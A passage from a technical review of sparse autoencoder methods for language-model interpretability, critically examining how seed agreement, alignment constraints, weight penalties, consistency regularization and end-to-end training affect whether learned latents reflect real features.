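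This doesn't establish that the shared latents are features. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 grew from about 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and these latents still made up 73% of the top 50. L1 is also the penalty that favors composed latents, so some of these 1,300 may combine PC1 with features that are active at the same time, which would lower the penalty in every run. Delisle and Tan's sharing measurements can't rule this out.

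Larger penalties can increase agreement while making reconstruction worse. On Pythia 1.4B, raising β from 0.1 to 10 increased the share of all latents that recurred from 67.5% to 92.8%, but L0 fell from about 63 to 8 and the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 23% to 54%. The safe range of β also depends on how the SAE is trained. In another GPT-2 experiment, which added a limit on the size of each gradient step, β = 0.3 left a typical SAE with only 53 active latents and no explained variance outside PC1.

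PC1 distorts reconstruction scores as well as agreement. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the total unexplained fraction is

w · (unexplained fraction along PC1) + (1 − w) · (unexplained fraction elsewhere)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w), and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. The SAE misses 33% of the remaining variance, but that is only 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.04%, of the total, so its explained variance is still 99.96%.

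Delisle and Tan prefer to fix this by subtracting the PC1 component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterward. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, up from 4–39.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved in every model, by as much as 33.9% in Qwen. For an existing SAE, leaving latents that overlap with PC1 out of the importance ranking raises sharing by a similar amount.

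They also checked whether the newly selected latents were more useful, by editing five of them to make a model switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the edits never worked on GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. When they excluded PC1-aligned latents, the edits worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. This evidence is modest, but it is better than agreement alone because the edits test what the latents do in the network.

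Neither remedy changes agreement across the whole dictionary much; it stays between 44% and 68%. PC1 explains why the most important latents fail to recur, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement between SAEs.

### When training rewards agreement

Unlike all of these methods, MFR includes agreement in its loss. In the PC1 example, two SAEs trained with MFR could satisfy the penalty by learning the same arbitrary direction u. Their tiles would then match perfectly without being any more real.

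An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that half of an SAE's latents are features and half are spurious. With separate training, 70% of the features and 20% of the spurious latents have a match in another SAE. The probability that a shared latent is a feature is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78

Now suppose that a penalty raises the two rates to 90% and 70%. The probability falls to

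0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56

The SAEs now agree on far more latents, but a latent they agree on is only slightly more likely to be real than not. If the SAEs started from the same dictionary and training never changed it, both match rates would be 100% and the probability that a matched latent is real would stay at 0.5.

A lack of agreement is about as informative with the penalty as without it, and is still a reason to doubt a latent. An unshared latent is a feature with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 0.27, under separate training, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, under the penalty, which rewards matching.

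The example holds the proportion of features fixed, whereas MFR is supposed to increase it. If the penalty raised it from 50% to 70%, a shared latent would be a feature with probability 0.75. The dictionary would be better, but a latent picked at random would already be a feature with probability 0.7, so the match would add only five percentage points. MFR could therefore achieve its goal while making agreement between its SAEs nearly useless as a sign that it had.

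Training more SAEs is a limited check on whether a latent is a feature, because matches in different runs are not independent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents recur either nearly always or almost never. If matches were independent, recurrence in eight other runs would make a latent almost certainly a feature. Suppose instead that half of latents are features, and that 70% of features and 10% of spurious latents always recur, the spurious ones because they reduce the loss. Even with unlimited runs, the probability that a latent that always recurs is a feature would be 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875.

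A fairer test of MFR would compare its latents with those of a reference SAE trained separately, without the agreement penalty, from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. Varying the reference SAE's k or activation rule would also expose some errors that come from the training setup. The test should measure how many more MFR latents than ordinary latents have a match in the reference. Marks and colleagues had already trained five SAEs without the penalty on GPT-2, so they could have made this comparison without further training if those SAEs didn't share starting weights with the MFR group. The test would still miss any feature that MFR finds and ordinary training doesn't.

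Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the problem by using agreement to select latents after training. They pooled latents from several separate SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones most likely to recur. After brief additional training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. Like MFR, this method requires several SAEs, but its recurrence rates come from SAEs that were not trained to agree. With further training, some latents moved toward directions that recur less often, which suggests that some unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

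A latent that passes such a check still needs a test of its effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds but treating an SAE's latents as one valid decomposition among several. It proposes three further tests: whether removing the latent removes the concept from the network's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behavior, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. The last test matters most for composed and absorbing latents, which can recur in every run and still carry part of another feature.

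## Can one autoencoder be regularized toward real features?

Several methods are meant to prevent spurious latents by constraining a single SAE's weights or adding a penalty to its loss. They don't require training several SAEs in parallel. Because the loss doesn't reward agreement between seeds, that agreement can still be used as an imperfect check on the latents.

### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung, who traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point, propose their own constraint in *Aligned Training*, on the relation between a latent's encoder direction u and its decoder direction d. They call the inner product u·d the latent's *alignment score*.

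If the activation vector is cd for some strength c, a latent without a bias fires at c(u·d) and adds c(u·d)d to the reconstruction. This matches the activation vector only if u·d = 1. A latent with a score near 0 barely responds to the direction it adds.

In pretrained SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the alignment scores cluster near 0 and near 1. For an SAE trained on a Pythia model, a latent's alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with its best cosine match in a larger SAE and 0.32 with its interpretability score, so alignment accounts for about 42% of the variance in the first and 10% in the second. Dead latents may explain part of the first correlation, because directions left over from random initialization would tend to have both low alignment scores and poor matches in the larger SAE.

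Aligned training gives every latent a score of exactly 1. The SAE learns d and a free vector a, and computes the encoder direction from them:

u = a + [(1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²] d

For example, let d = (0.8, 0.6) and a = (1, 0). Then a·d = 0.8 and ‖d‖² = 1, so the formula adds 0.2d to a:

u = (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0.8, 0.6) = (1.16, 0.12)

The inner product is now 1.16 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 1. The formula changes only the part of a along d, so the part perpendicular to d remains free.

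An SAE needs this freedom when features overlap. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a latent should detect only the first. With tied weights, as in MFR, the latent's encoder direction is (1, 0), so it reads 0.8 when only the second feature is on. The encoder direction (1, −1.33) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and it satisfies the alignment constraint. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between encoder and decoder directions, with lower values for latents that resemble others. In Brzozowski and Chung's comparison, tying the weights reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

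Aligned training improved both stability and reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung tested ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with three dictionary sizes and four penalty weights, and report better reconstruction than ordinary training at matched L0 in every setting. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the gains were clearest when many latents could fire. With a dictionary size of 4,096, about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs, and almost none were with aligned training. The advantages persisted when they increased the training data from 50 million to 500 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that changes to an SAE's architecture or loss can make it more stable but tend to lower explained variance, so it is unusual for a method to improve both stability and reconstruction.

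The constraint u·d = 1 prevents a latent from dying because u and d both shrink to zero, since the product of their lengths must be at least 1. A latent can still die if its bias becomes very negative, so the constraint doesn't guarantee the near-absence of dead latents found in experiments.

Dictionaries from different seeds also matched more closely. On Gemma, the difference appeared early in training, which suggests that the method makes runs converge and doesn't merely give them similar starting points. But the similarity score averages over every latent, and dead latents lower it. If 20% of latents are dead and match at the chance level of about 0.09, while live latents average 0.7, the overall score is 0.58. If the dead latents then matched as well as the others, the score would rise to 0.7 without any live latent becoming more stable. Comparing only live latents would show how much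 of the gain comes from having fewer dead ones.

The test closest to a search for spurious latents is spurious correlation removal (SCR). The experimenter trains a classifier to predict, say, a person's profession from data in which profession correlates with gender, then sets the latents that encode gender to zero. The score depends on how well the classifier works afterward on balanced data. Aligned training did better on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, ordinary training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was better above that. A higher L0 means a less selective SAE, so the Gemma result doesn't support Brzozowski and Chung's interpretation that the benefit grows as the SAE has to be more selective. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, where aligned training had no advantage on Gemma.

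### What the alignment constraint rules out

Brzozowski and Chung claim that an aligned SAE has slightly fewer parameters than an ordinary one while "expressing the same space of reachable weights". The second part of this claim is incorrect. Suppose a latent has an alignment score of 0.5. Doubling u and halving d changes neither the latent's contribution nor its score. Raising the score to 1 requires changing what the latent does. The constraint therefore removes one degree of freedom per latent, which is why it saves one parameter per latent. Brzozowski and Chung also contradict their claim when they explain the stability results by saying that the constraint shrinks the set of reachable weights.

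The lost freedom can matter for a feature that is either off or on at strength 1, if other features sometimes add interference of up to 0.5 along its direction w. A ReLU latent with u = 2w, d = w and a bias of −1 fires at 1 when the feature is on without interference, and never fires when the feature is off. It doubles any interference that occurs while the feature is on, but this seldom happens if the feature is rare. Its alignment score is 2. An aligned latent can reconstruct the feature at the right strength only with a bias of 0, and then interference makes it fire when the feature is off. For a feature whose strength varies widely, a score near 1 is better, because the reconstruction has to grow at the same rate as the feature.

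Restricting the set of possible SAEs can't create a better optimum, so the improvement in reconstruction must come from easier training. Brzozowski and Chung suggest this by comparing their method to convolutional networks, which are restricted linear networks that learn images more effectively. This is a good reason to use aligned training, but it also means the advantage could shrink with better optimizers or much longer runs.

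The constraint does nothing to prevent composition or absorption. A composed latent with u = d = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 has a score of exactly 1. In the absorption example, where "short" (w₂) appears only together with "begins with S" (w₁), these two latents reconstruct every input perfectly:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Begins with S", except "short" | w₁ − w₂ | w₁ | 1 |
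| "Short" | √2 w₂ | (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1 |

The alignment score can therefore help to identify latents that are noise, but it can't distinguish a pure latent from a mixture.

### Penalizing large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook add a standard tool of machine learning to the loss, a penalty on the size of the weights:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖U‖² + ‖D‖²)

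‖U‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared entries of the encoder and decoder matrices. In the language-model experiments, the decoder columns have length 1, so only the encoder term varies.

This penalty moves a latent's encoder direction toward its decoder direction, because the shortest u with u·d = 1 is d itself. In the earlier example of overlapping features, the penalty is 2.78λ for the encoder direction (1, −1.33) but only λ for (1, 0), so it discourages the SAE from filtering out a neighboring feature. The penalty also removes latents that contribute little. The penalty on a latent's weights is the same however often the latent fires, but its benefit to reconstruction is proportional to how often it fires. Latents for rare features are therefore the first for which the penalty outweighs the benefit.

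Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M. They counted a latent as live if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions was above 0.1, regardless of whether it fired. At k = 40, all 16,384 latents were live without the penalty, but only 1,699 were live with it. Among live latents, the fraction that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% without the penalty to about 35% with it, measured by the same strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used.

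The penalty raised the shared fraction from 2% of 16,384 latents to 35% of 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from about 330 to about 590. The penalty therefore did more than discard unshared latents, but most of the apparent improvement comes from the smaller total. The 2% baseline is also surprisingly low. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents recurred in unpenalized SAEs twice as wide, although they used a different Pythia model and trained on 8 billion tokens.

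A comparison with an unpenalized SAE of about 1,700 latents would show how much of the gain depends on the penalty. Narrower SAEs tend to agree more across seeds, so this one might do nearly as well. Jedryszek and Crook suspect it would learn largely similar latents, but they leave the comparison to future work. Even if they are right, the penalty could be a convenient way to find a suitable dictionary size without training SAEs at many widths.

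Experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, give some evidence that dictionary size isn't the whole explanation. With tied initial weights and decoder columns of length 1, an L1 weight penalty raised the shared fraction from 1.7% to 14.1%. The fraction was the same when counting only live latents, so hardly any latents had collapsed. With an L2 penalty, the shared fraction was 12.5% of all latents and 22.5% of live ones. At least on small images, a weight penalty can increase agreement without shrinking the dictionary.

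### Did the weight penalty improve steering?

Jedryszek and Crook also tested *steering*, because latents that agree between seeds may not be useful. They added five times a latent's decoder direction to the network's activations while it generated text, and a language model judged whether the text had moved toward the concept in the latent's description. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE at k = 40 and tested each on three prompts.

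Every unpenalized latent in the sample received a valid description, but only 185 of the 300 penalized latents did. The success rate therefore depends on how one treats the other 115:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among described latents | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Successes if latents without a description count as failures | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |

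The first comparison is appropriate for someone who steers only with latents that have a description. The second is better for judging the whole dictionary, and there the difference could easily be chance. Even if the three prompts for each latent were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The penalized dictionary also has far fewer live latents. At the sampled success rates, steering once with each live latent would produce about 1,000 successes without the penalty and 140 with it, although many of the 1,000 might be near-duplicates. There was no comparison with random directions, so some successes in both groups may be errors by the judge.

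Jedryszek and Crook initially expected the penalty to help by making decoder directions closer to perpendicular. They tested this with a measure from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions, which in toy models is lowest at the correct L0. At k = 40, it was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 for live latents with it, both above the 0.035 expected of random directions. They therefore attribute the better steering to the removal of redundant latents that would otherwise interfere. But steering adds only one decoder direction, so removing other latents can raise the success rate only by changing which latents are available to sample.

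The penalty also raised the correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success from 0.06 to 0.14. But a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2% of the variance, so the interpretability score is still a poor predictor of whether a latent can steer the network.

### Cross-sample consistency

Neither alignment nor small weights target absorption, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, propose a penalty designed for it. They argue that absorption and splitting occur because ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. Nothing requires an SAE to use the same latent for a concept from one input to the next. Their penalty, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), depends on a latent's activations over a whole batch:

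penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖z_j‖)

For each latent i, j is the other latent whose decoder direction is most similar to i's, and ρᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. The norm ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

In the absorption example, suppose "begins with S" is on alone for 75 inputs in a batch and together with "short" for another 25, always at strength 1. The correct dictionary has latents along the two features' directions, w₁ and w₂. Under full absorption, the "short" latent takes over the entire "begins with S" component on the 25 shared inputs. Under partial absorption, it takes over a fraction α = 0.37 of that component. All three dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly.

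| Dictionary | L1 penalty, summed over the batch | ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ | ρ² | C²R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 125 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial absorption | 117.5 | 14.5 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Full absorption | 110.4 | 15.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 |

L1 favors full absorption, and C²R favors the correct dictionary.

Jin and colleagues describe the batch norms as a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, but the third column shows that the norms alone favor *partial* absorption. Their own derivation implies this. They prove that the sum of the norms rises with α only when

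α ≥ 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the total squared activation of the general feature on inputs where it appears alone, and B is that of the specific feature. Below this threshold, the sum falls as α increases. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of absorbing pairs were above the threshold, and the median ratio A/B was about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.10. The norms therefore discourage severe absorption but favor a little of it. The correct dictionary has the lowest penalty in the example because its two directions are perpendicular, which makes ρ zero.

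Much of the method's effect may therefore come from pushing decoder directions apart. This is a problem if the target network's features overlap. For example, "January" and "February" may have similar directions in the network, and an SAE that represented both correctly would be penalized. The paper's abstract describes C²R as penalizing similar latents for firing together, but the formula contains no such term. The penalty is the same for two similar latents that never fire on the same input as for two with equal norms that always do.

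### How much did C²R reduce splitting and absorption?

Jin and colleagues added C²R to BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions without regard to activations. These are averages over five seeds at k = 100:

| SAE | KL score | Absorption | Latents per letter | Nearest-neighbor cosine |
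|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.9628 | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 |

The KL score resembles loss recovered but measures changes in the network's entire output distribution. It is 1 if the SAE leaves the distribution unchanged and 0 if the SAE is no better than zeroing the activation.

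C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds without measurably worsening reconstruction. It also reduced absorption on Llama 3 8B, from 0.147 to 0.041, and continued to reduce it when Jin and colleagues changed the layer or the training text. This is the strongest result for any method in this family, because the absorption test compares latents with a known property of words and isn't part of the loss. But Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, with a KL score only 0.003 lower. C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for absorption overlap.

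The effect on splitting was tiny. The measure counts how many latents a classifier needs to recognize each of the 26 possible first letters. An average of 1.04 means one letter needed a second latent, and 1.10 means two or three did. On Qwen3 8B, all the methods had the same score.

C²R's penalty directly lowers the cosine in the last column, so a low value mainly shows that training minimized its loss. Jin and colleagues instead call the cosine a measure of composition and conclude from it that C²R learns more atomic features. An SAE with a frozen random decoder would have a lower cosine than every method in the table, because the average nearest-neighbor cosine for 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.09.

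When Jin and colleagues removed the factor ρ² in an ablation, the interpretability score rose from 0.924 to 0.987, but the KL score dropped to 0.844. A researcher choosing a version by interpretability score would have picked the one that damaged the network's output most.

The main practical choice is the weight of the penalty. Jin and colleagues used 5, the largest value they tried that didn't harm reconstruction. At 10, absorption fell further, to 0.043, but the KL score dropped from 0.963 to 0.952. To save time, they computed the penalty every fifth step and searched for each latent's neighbor only within a random eighth of the dictionary. A given pair of similar latents is therefore compared about once every 40 steps, or some 6,000 times over the run. Computed this way, the penalty adds roughly a tenth to the training time.

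### Penalizing latents that decompose

A composed latent such as "green circle" should be easy to rebuild from a few simpler directions. Bussmann and colleagues had demonstrated this by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of an ordinary one. Their *meta SAE* broke down a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns this diagnosis into a training penalty:

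pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

loss = ordinary SAE loss + (λ/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction dᵢ, and σ² sets how close a reconstruction must be to incur a large penalty. For a direction of length 1 and σ² = 1, the penalty is 1 if the meta SAE reconstructs the direction perfectly and 0.37 if its reconstruction is zero. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta SAE.

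The penalty's gradient doesn't lead a composed latent toward its components. With the meta SAE frozen, it moves dᵢ in the direction of dᵢ − d̂ᵢ, the part that the meta SAE failed to reconstruct. If the latent is (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and the meta SAE has learned w₁ and w₂ exactly, that part is zero, so the penalty is at its maximum but its gradient is zero. If the reconstruction is imperfect, the penalty moves the latent toward the unreconstructed part, not toward w₁ or w₂. A latent that points along w₁ alone is just as easy to reconstruct and gets the same penalty. The method therefore penalizes redundancy in the dictionary, whether the redundant latent is pure or a mixture.

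Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 latents. The main measure was φ, the correlation between two latents' on/off firing. The best setting reduced the average absolute φ over all pairs by 7.5%. It also raised the average score on a test of the latents' descriptions from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of matched latents improved.

The reduction in φ may be smaller than it appears. The baseline SAE had an average φ of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215, with very little variation between them. The penalized SAE's value was about 0.00210, only 2% below those four. Unless the measurements differed, the baseline had an unusually high φ.

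Of the four methods, this one most clearly worsened reconstruction, raising the loss by 9.3%. The penalized SAE increased the network's next-token error by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A milder setting reduced φ by 3.5% and raised reconstruction loss by only 1.8%. The strongest penalty raised reconstruction loss by 13–20% and made the latents less independent, increasing φ by about 3%.

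Descriptions improved similarly on Gemma 2 9B, by 8.6%. But Levinson calls the Gemma results only directional, because training hadn't converged. The intact network's reported error of 7.12 also suggests a problem with the evaluation, because it is equivalent to choosing among about 1,200 equally likely tokens, compared with 32 for the much weaker GPT-2 Large.

Levinson didn't measure absorption and gave only examples as evidence on splitting. In Gemma, one latent for "cookies" covered both baking and web browsers. With the penalty, one latent covered baking and two covered browsers. In GPT-2 Large, a single latent for "let" became three with the penalty, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

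The "cookies" example looks like a mixture being separated, since the two meanings have little in common. The "let" example could equally be the kind of splitting that C²R is meant to prevent, in which an SAE divides a real general feature into fragments. Which description is right depends on whether GPT-2 treats the three uses differently, which the decomposability penalty does not measure. Steering with each of the three latents could test this, by showing whether the network's continuations differ in the expected ways.

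### Selection across successive runs

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs one after another and keep the latents that matter most to the target network's predictions. After each run, they score each latent by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next-token loss along its decoder direction. This estimates how much a small change in the latent's contribution would change the loss. They select the smallest group of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, copy their encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze those directions, and train everything else from scratch.

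On Gemma 2 2B, seven such cycles with 65,000 latents left a core of 197 latents that had passed the last two selections. SAEs trained with this core showed less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on causal editing, but their interpretability fell sharply at low L0. The search takes a lot of compute because it requires seven runs, although reusing the finished core adds no compute to training.

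Surviving several cycles is weaker evidence than recurring across independent seeds, because each SAE is given the encoder directions selected from the previous one. The core latents were also exempt from the sparsity limit during the search, so they had more chances to accumulate a high score. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with 197 random directions as its core, and it gradually stopped using them, which shows that the selected directions are better than random ones. A core chosen from a trained SAE by firing rate would have been a harder comparison and could have shown whether the gradient adds anything.

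Of these five methods, only distillation uses the target network's computation beyond the layer that supplies the activations. Replacing all the later layers with random ones would leave those activations unchanged, so aligned training, weight penalties, C²R and MetaSAEs would produce the same dictionaries. These four methods can make a dictionary tidier, but they can't favor directions that the network goes on to use. Distillation would select different latents, but it uses the gradient only to choose among latents after training, and a reconstruction loss still shapes their directions.

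## Can the training loss use the target network's own computation?

Braun and colleagues used the target network's later layers to train *end-to-end SAEs*. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the frozen network, let the network finish its computation, and trained the SAE to preserve the output.

Their main experiment used the activations that enter layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. One training step goes as follows:

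1. The network processes a text as usual. This gives h, the activation entering layer 6, and y, the network's probabilities for the next token.
2. The SAE computes its latents z and the reconstruction ĥ.
3. The network runs again from layer 6 with ĥ in place of h. This gives new activations ĥ⁽⁷⁾, ĥ⁽⁸⁾ and so on at the later layers, and finally new probabilities ŷ.
4. The loss compares the two runs. Its gradient passes back through the later layers to the SAE, and only the SAE's weights change.

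Braun and colleagues compared three losses:

local = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

end-to-end = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

end-to-end with downstream terms = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁ + (β/n) Σₖ ‖h⁽ᵏ⁾ − ĥ⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The local loss is the classic one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The sum in the last loss runs over the activations at later layers, and n is the number of remaining layers. Neither end-to-end loss contains ‖h − ĥ‖², so neither directly penalizes differences between ĥ and h at layer 6.

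### Why the size of an error says little about its effect

For a small reconstruction error e = ĥ − h, the change in the output is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

where the matrix G depends on how sensitive the network's output is to each direction at h. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses this matrix to explain why activations that are close together can produce very different outputs, although its experiments don't compute it. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01. An error of 0.1 along the first direction changes the output by 0.02, and an error of 1 along the second changes it by only 0.005. The second error is 100 times as large when squared but does a quarter of the damage.

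Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to activations in language models and found that a vector's length correlated only weakly with the change in the network's loss. The effects of vectors of the same length differed by as much as a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. An ordinary SAE penalizes errors of the same length equally, so it can use latents on directions that hardly affect the output.

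### The same output with fewer latents

Braun and colleagues gave each SAE 46,080 latents and trained it on about 400 million tokens. They then picked one SAE of each type so that the three raised GPT-2's cross-entropy by similar amounts:

| SAE | Increase in cross-entropy | L0 | Latents in use | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 11 h 20 min |
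| End-to-end with downstream terms | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 11 h 24 min |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE. When the SAEs had the same L0, between 50 and 300, both types of end-to-end SAE raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did.

Across the three layers tested, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The extra compute doesn't seem to explain its advantage, because doubling the local SAE's training data or widening its dictionary by two thirds barely helped. Braun and colleagues had also chosen their general training settings to suit the local SAE.

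Braun and colleagues conclude that the local SAE must be learning features that aren't the most important ones for the network's performance. The best example is in layer 10, where the local SAE had 593 latents in a group whose directions point away from the first principal component of the activations, and the SAE with downstream terms had 2. This component is very large at the first token of a text, but its exact value hardly matters at later tokens. When they replaced its value at later tokens with its value from another text, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 components. The SAE with downstream terms reconstructed the component well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) and badly elsewhere (0.262), so it appears to have dropped information the network doesn't need.

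There is also some evidence that adding downstream terms to the loss reduces feature splitting. In one group of layer-6 latents that predict words such as "However" and "Finally", 67 came from the local SAE and 3 from the SAE trained with downstream terms. But these groups are hand-picked, and in another group, where most latents are for the marker between documents, 2 came from the local SAE and 48 from the other.

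### A different path to the same output

The main objection to the end-to-end loss is that ĥ might produce the right output through computations the network doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues raise the objection themselves, and a small example shows how this could happen.

Suppose every activation is h = (s, 0), with s between 0 and 1. The next layer computes

a = (h₁, ReLU(h₂ − 5))

and the network outputs a₁ + a₂. On ordinary inputs h₂ is 0, so the second unit never fires and the output is s. Now take an SAE whose single latent fires at s, has the decoder direction (0, 1), and comes with a decoder bias of (0, 5). It reconstructs h as (0, 5 + s). The next layer then computes (0, s), and the output is again s.

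The KL divergence is zero, and the L1 penalty is the same as for the correct latent, yet the target network's activations never vary along (0, 1). An ordinary reconstruction loss would have prevented this spurious latent, since the squared error here is at least 25.

This can happen only if ĥ is far from h or differs from it in directions that don't affect the end-to-end loss. When the error is small, the approximation with G holds, and the end-to-end loss is a reconstruction loss that weights some directions more than others.

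In GPT-2, the end-to-end SAE's reconstruction ĥ is often far from the original activation h. At layer 6, excluding the first token, ĥ had on average 31% of the length of h, compared with 92% for the local SAE. The network can partly undo this shrinkage because it rescales activations before each layer. The L1 penalty probably encourages the shrinkage, since the rescaling limits the effect on the output.

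Shrinking still changes the later computation, because each layer of GPT-2 adds its result to the activation it received. Suppose that h = (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 2), which gives (10, 2). If the SAE shrinks h to (3.1, 0), the layer's input is the same after rescaling, so the layer still adds (0, 2). But the sum is now (3.1, 2), which is at an angle of 33° from the first axis instead of 11°.

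The layer-by-layer errors confirm that the end-to-end SAE changes how the network reaches its output. At every later layer, its activations were much further from the originals than the local SAE's were, although the two SAEs damaged the output equally. Correcting for length greatly reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

### What the downstream terms fix

In the example with two routes, the downstream term at the next layer is ‖(s, 0) − (0, s)‖² = 2s² for the wrong latent and 0 for the correct one, so it breaks the tie between them. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with downstream terms had nearly the same errors in later layers as the local SAE and about as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE. Their automated interpretability scores were no worse than the local SAE's at similar L0, and were higher at two of three layers when the SAEs had a similar effect on cross-entropy.

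However, the downstream terms bring back some of the problem that end-to-end training is meant to solve. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an error that doesn't affect the next layer's computation still passes through at full size. The downstream terms penalize that error, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct useless directions. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may encourage less important features. Their example of a dropped direction comes from layer 10, where they set β to 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. I suspect a larger β would have made the SAE keep that direction.

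### Useful latents that don't recur

The downstream terms also affect agreement between seeds. Two SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar latents if they were local or had downstream terms, but quite different ones if they were end-to-end. L0 and the increase in cross-entropy were stable across seeds for all three types. Braun and colleagues infer that many different sets of latents can give the same output distribution through different paths.

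Each end-to-end SAE is better than a local one at preserving the output with few latents, but its individual latents depend heavily on the seed. Usefulness therefore conflicts with agreement between SAEs, which mutual feature regularization relies on as the sign of a real feature. A latent that doesn't recur across seeds isn't necessarily spurious, since SAEs can select different real features. But the errors at later layers independently suggest that the end-to-end SAEs use unusual paths, and adding downstream terms reduced both these errors and the dependence on the seed. The simplest explanation is that many end-to-end latents are arbitrary solutions, like the latent along (0, 1) in the example.

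Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found similar evidence in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They moved activations along SAE directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Directions from end-to-end SAEs had no stronger effect than those from ordinary SAEs. This is surprising because the end-to-end method is designed to find directions that matter to the output. According to Olmo and colleagues, Lee and Heimersheim hypothesize that end-to-end SAEs exploit parts of the activation space that the network doesn't normally use.

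Braun and colleagues consider whether their method is subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that. This is a fair defense of the loss, but when the latents are trained to lower KL divergence, a low value is no longer independent evidence that they are features.

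Researchers can instead use the network's output only for evaluation. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) extends Braun and colleagues' KL measure and adds an ablation test, which sets the most strongly active latents to zero and records how much further the output moves from the original. This checks whether the latents affect the output, but a large effect can be misleading. Delisle and Tan's tiles had large ablation effects mostly because removing one tile left its partners' errors uncancelled.

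### Fine-tuning at the end of training

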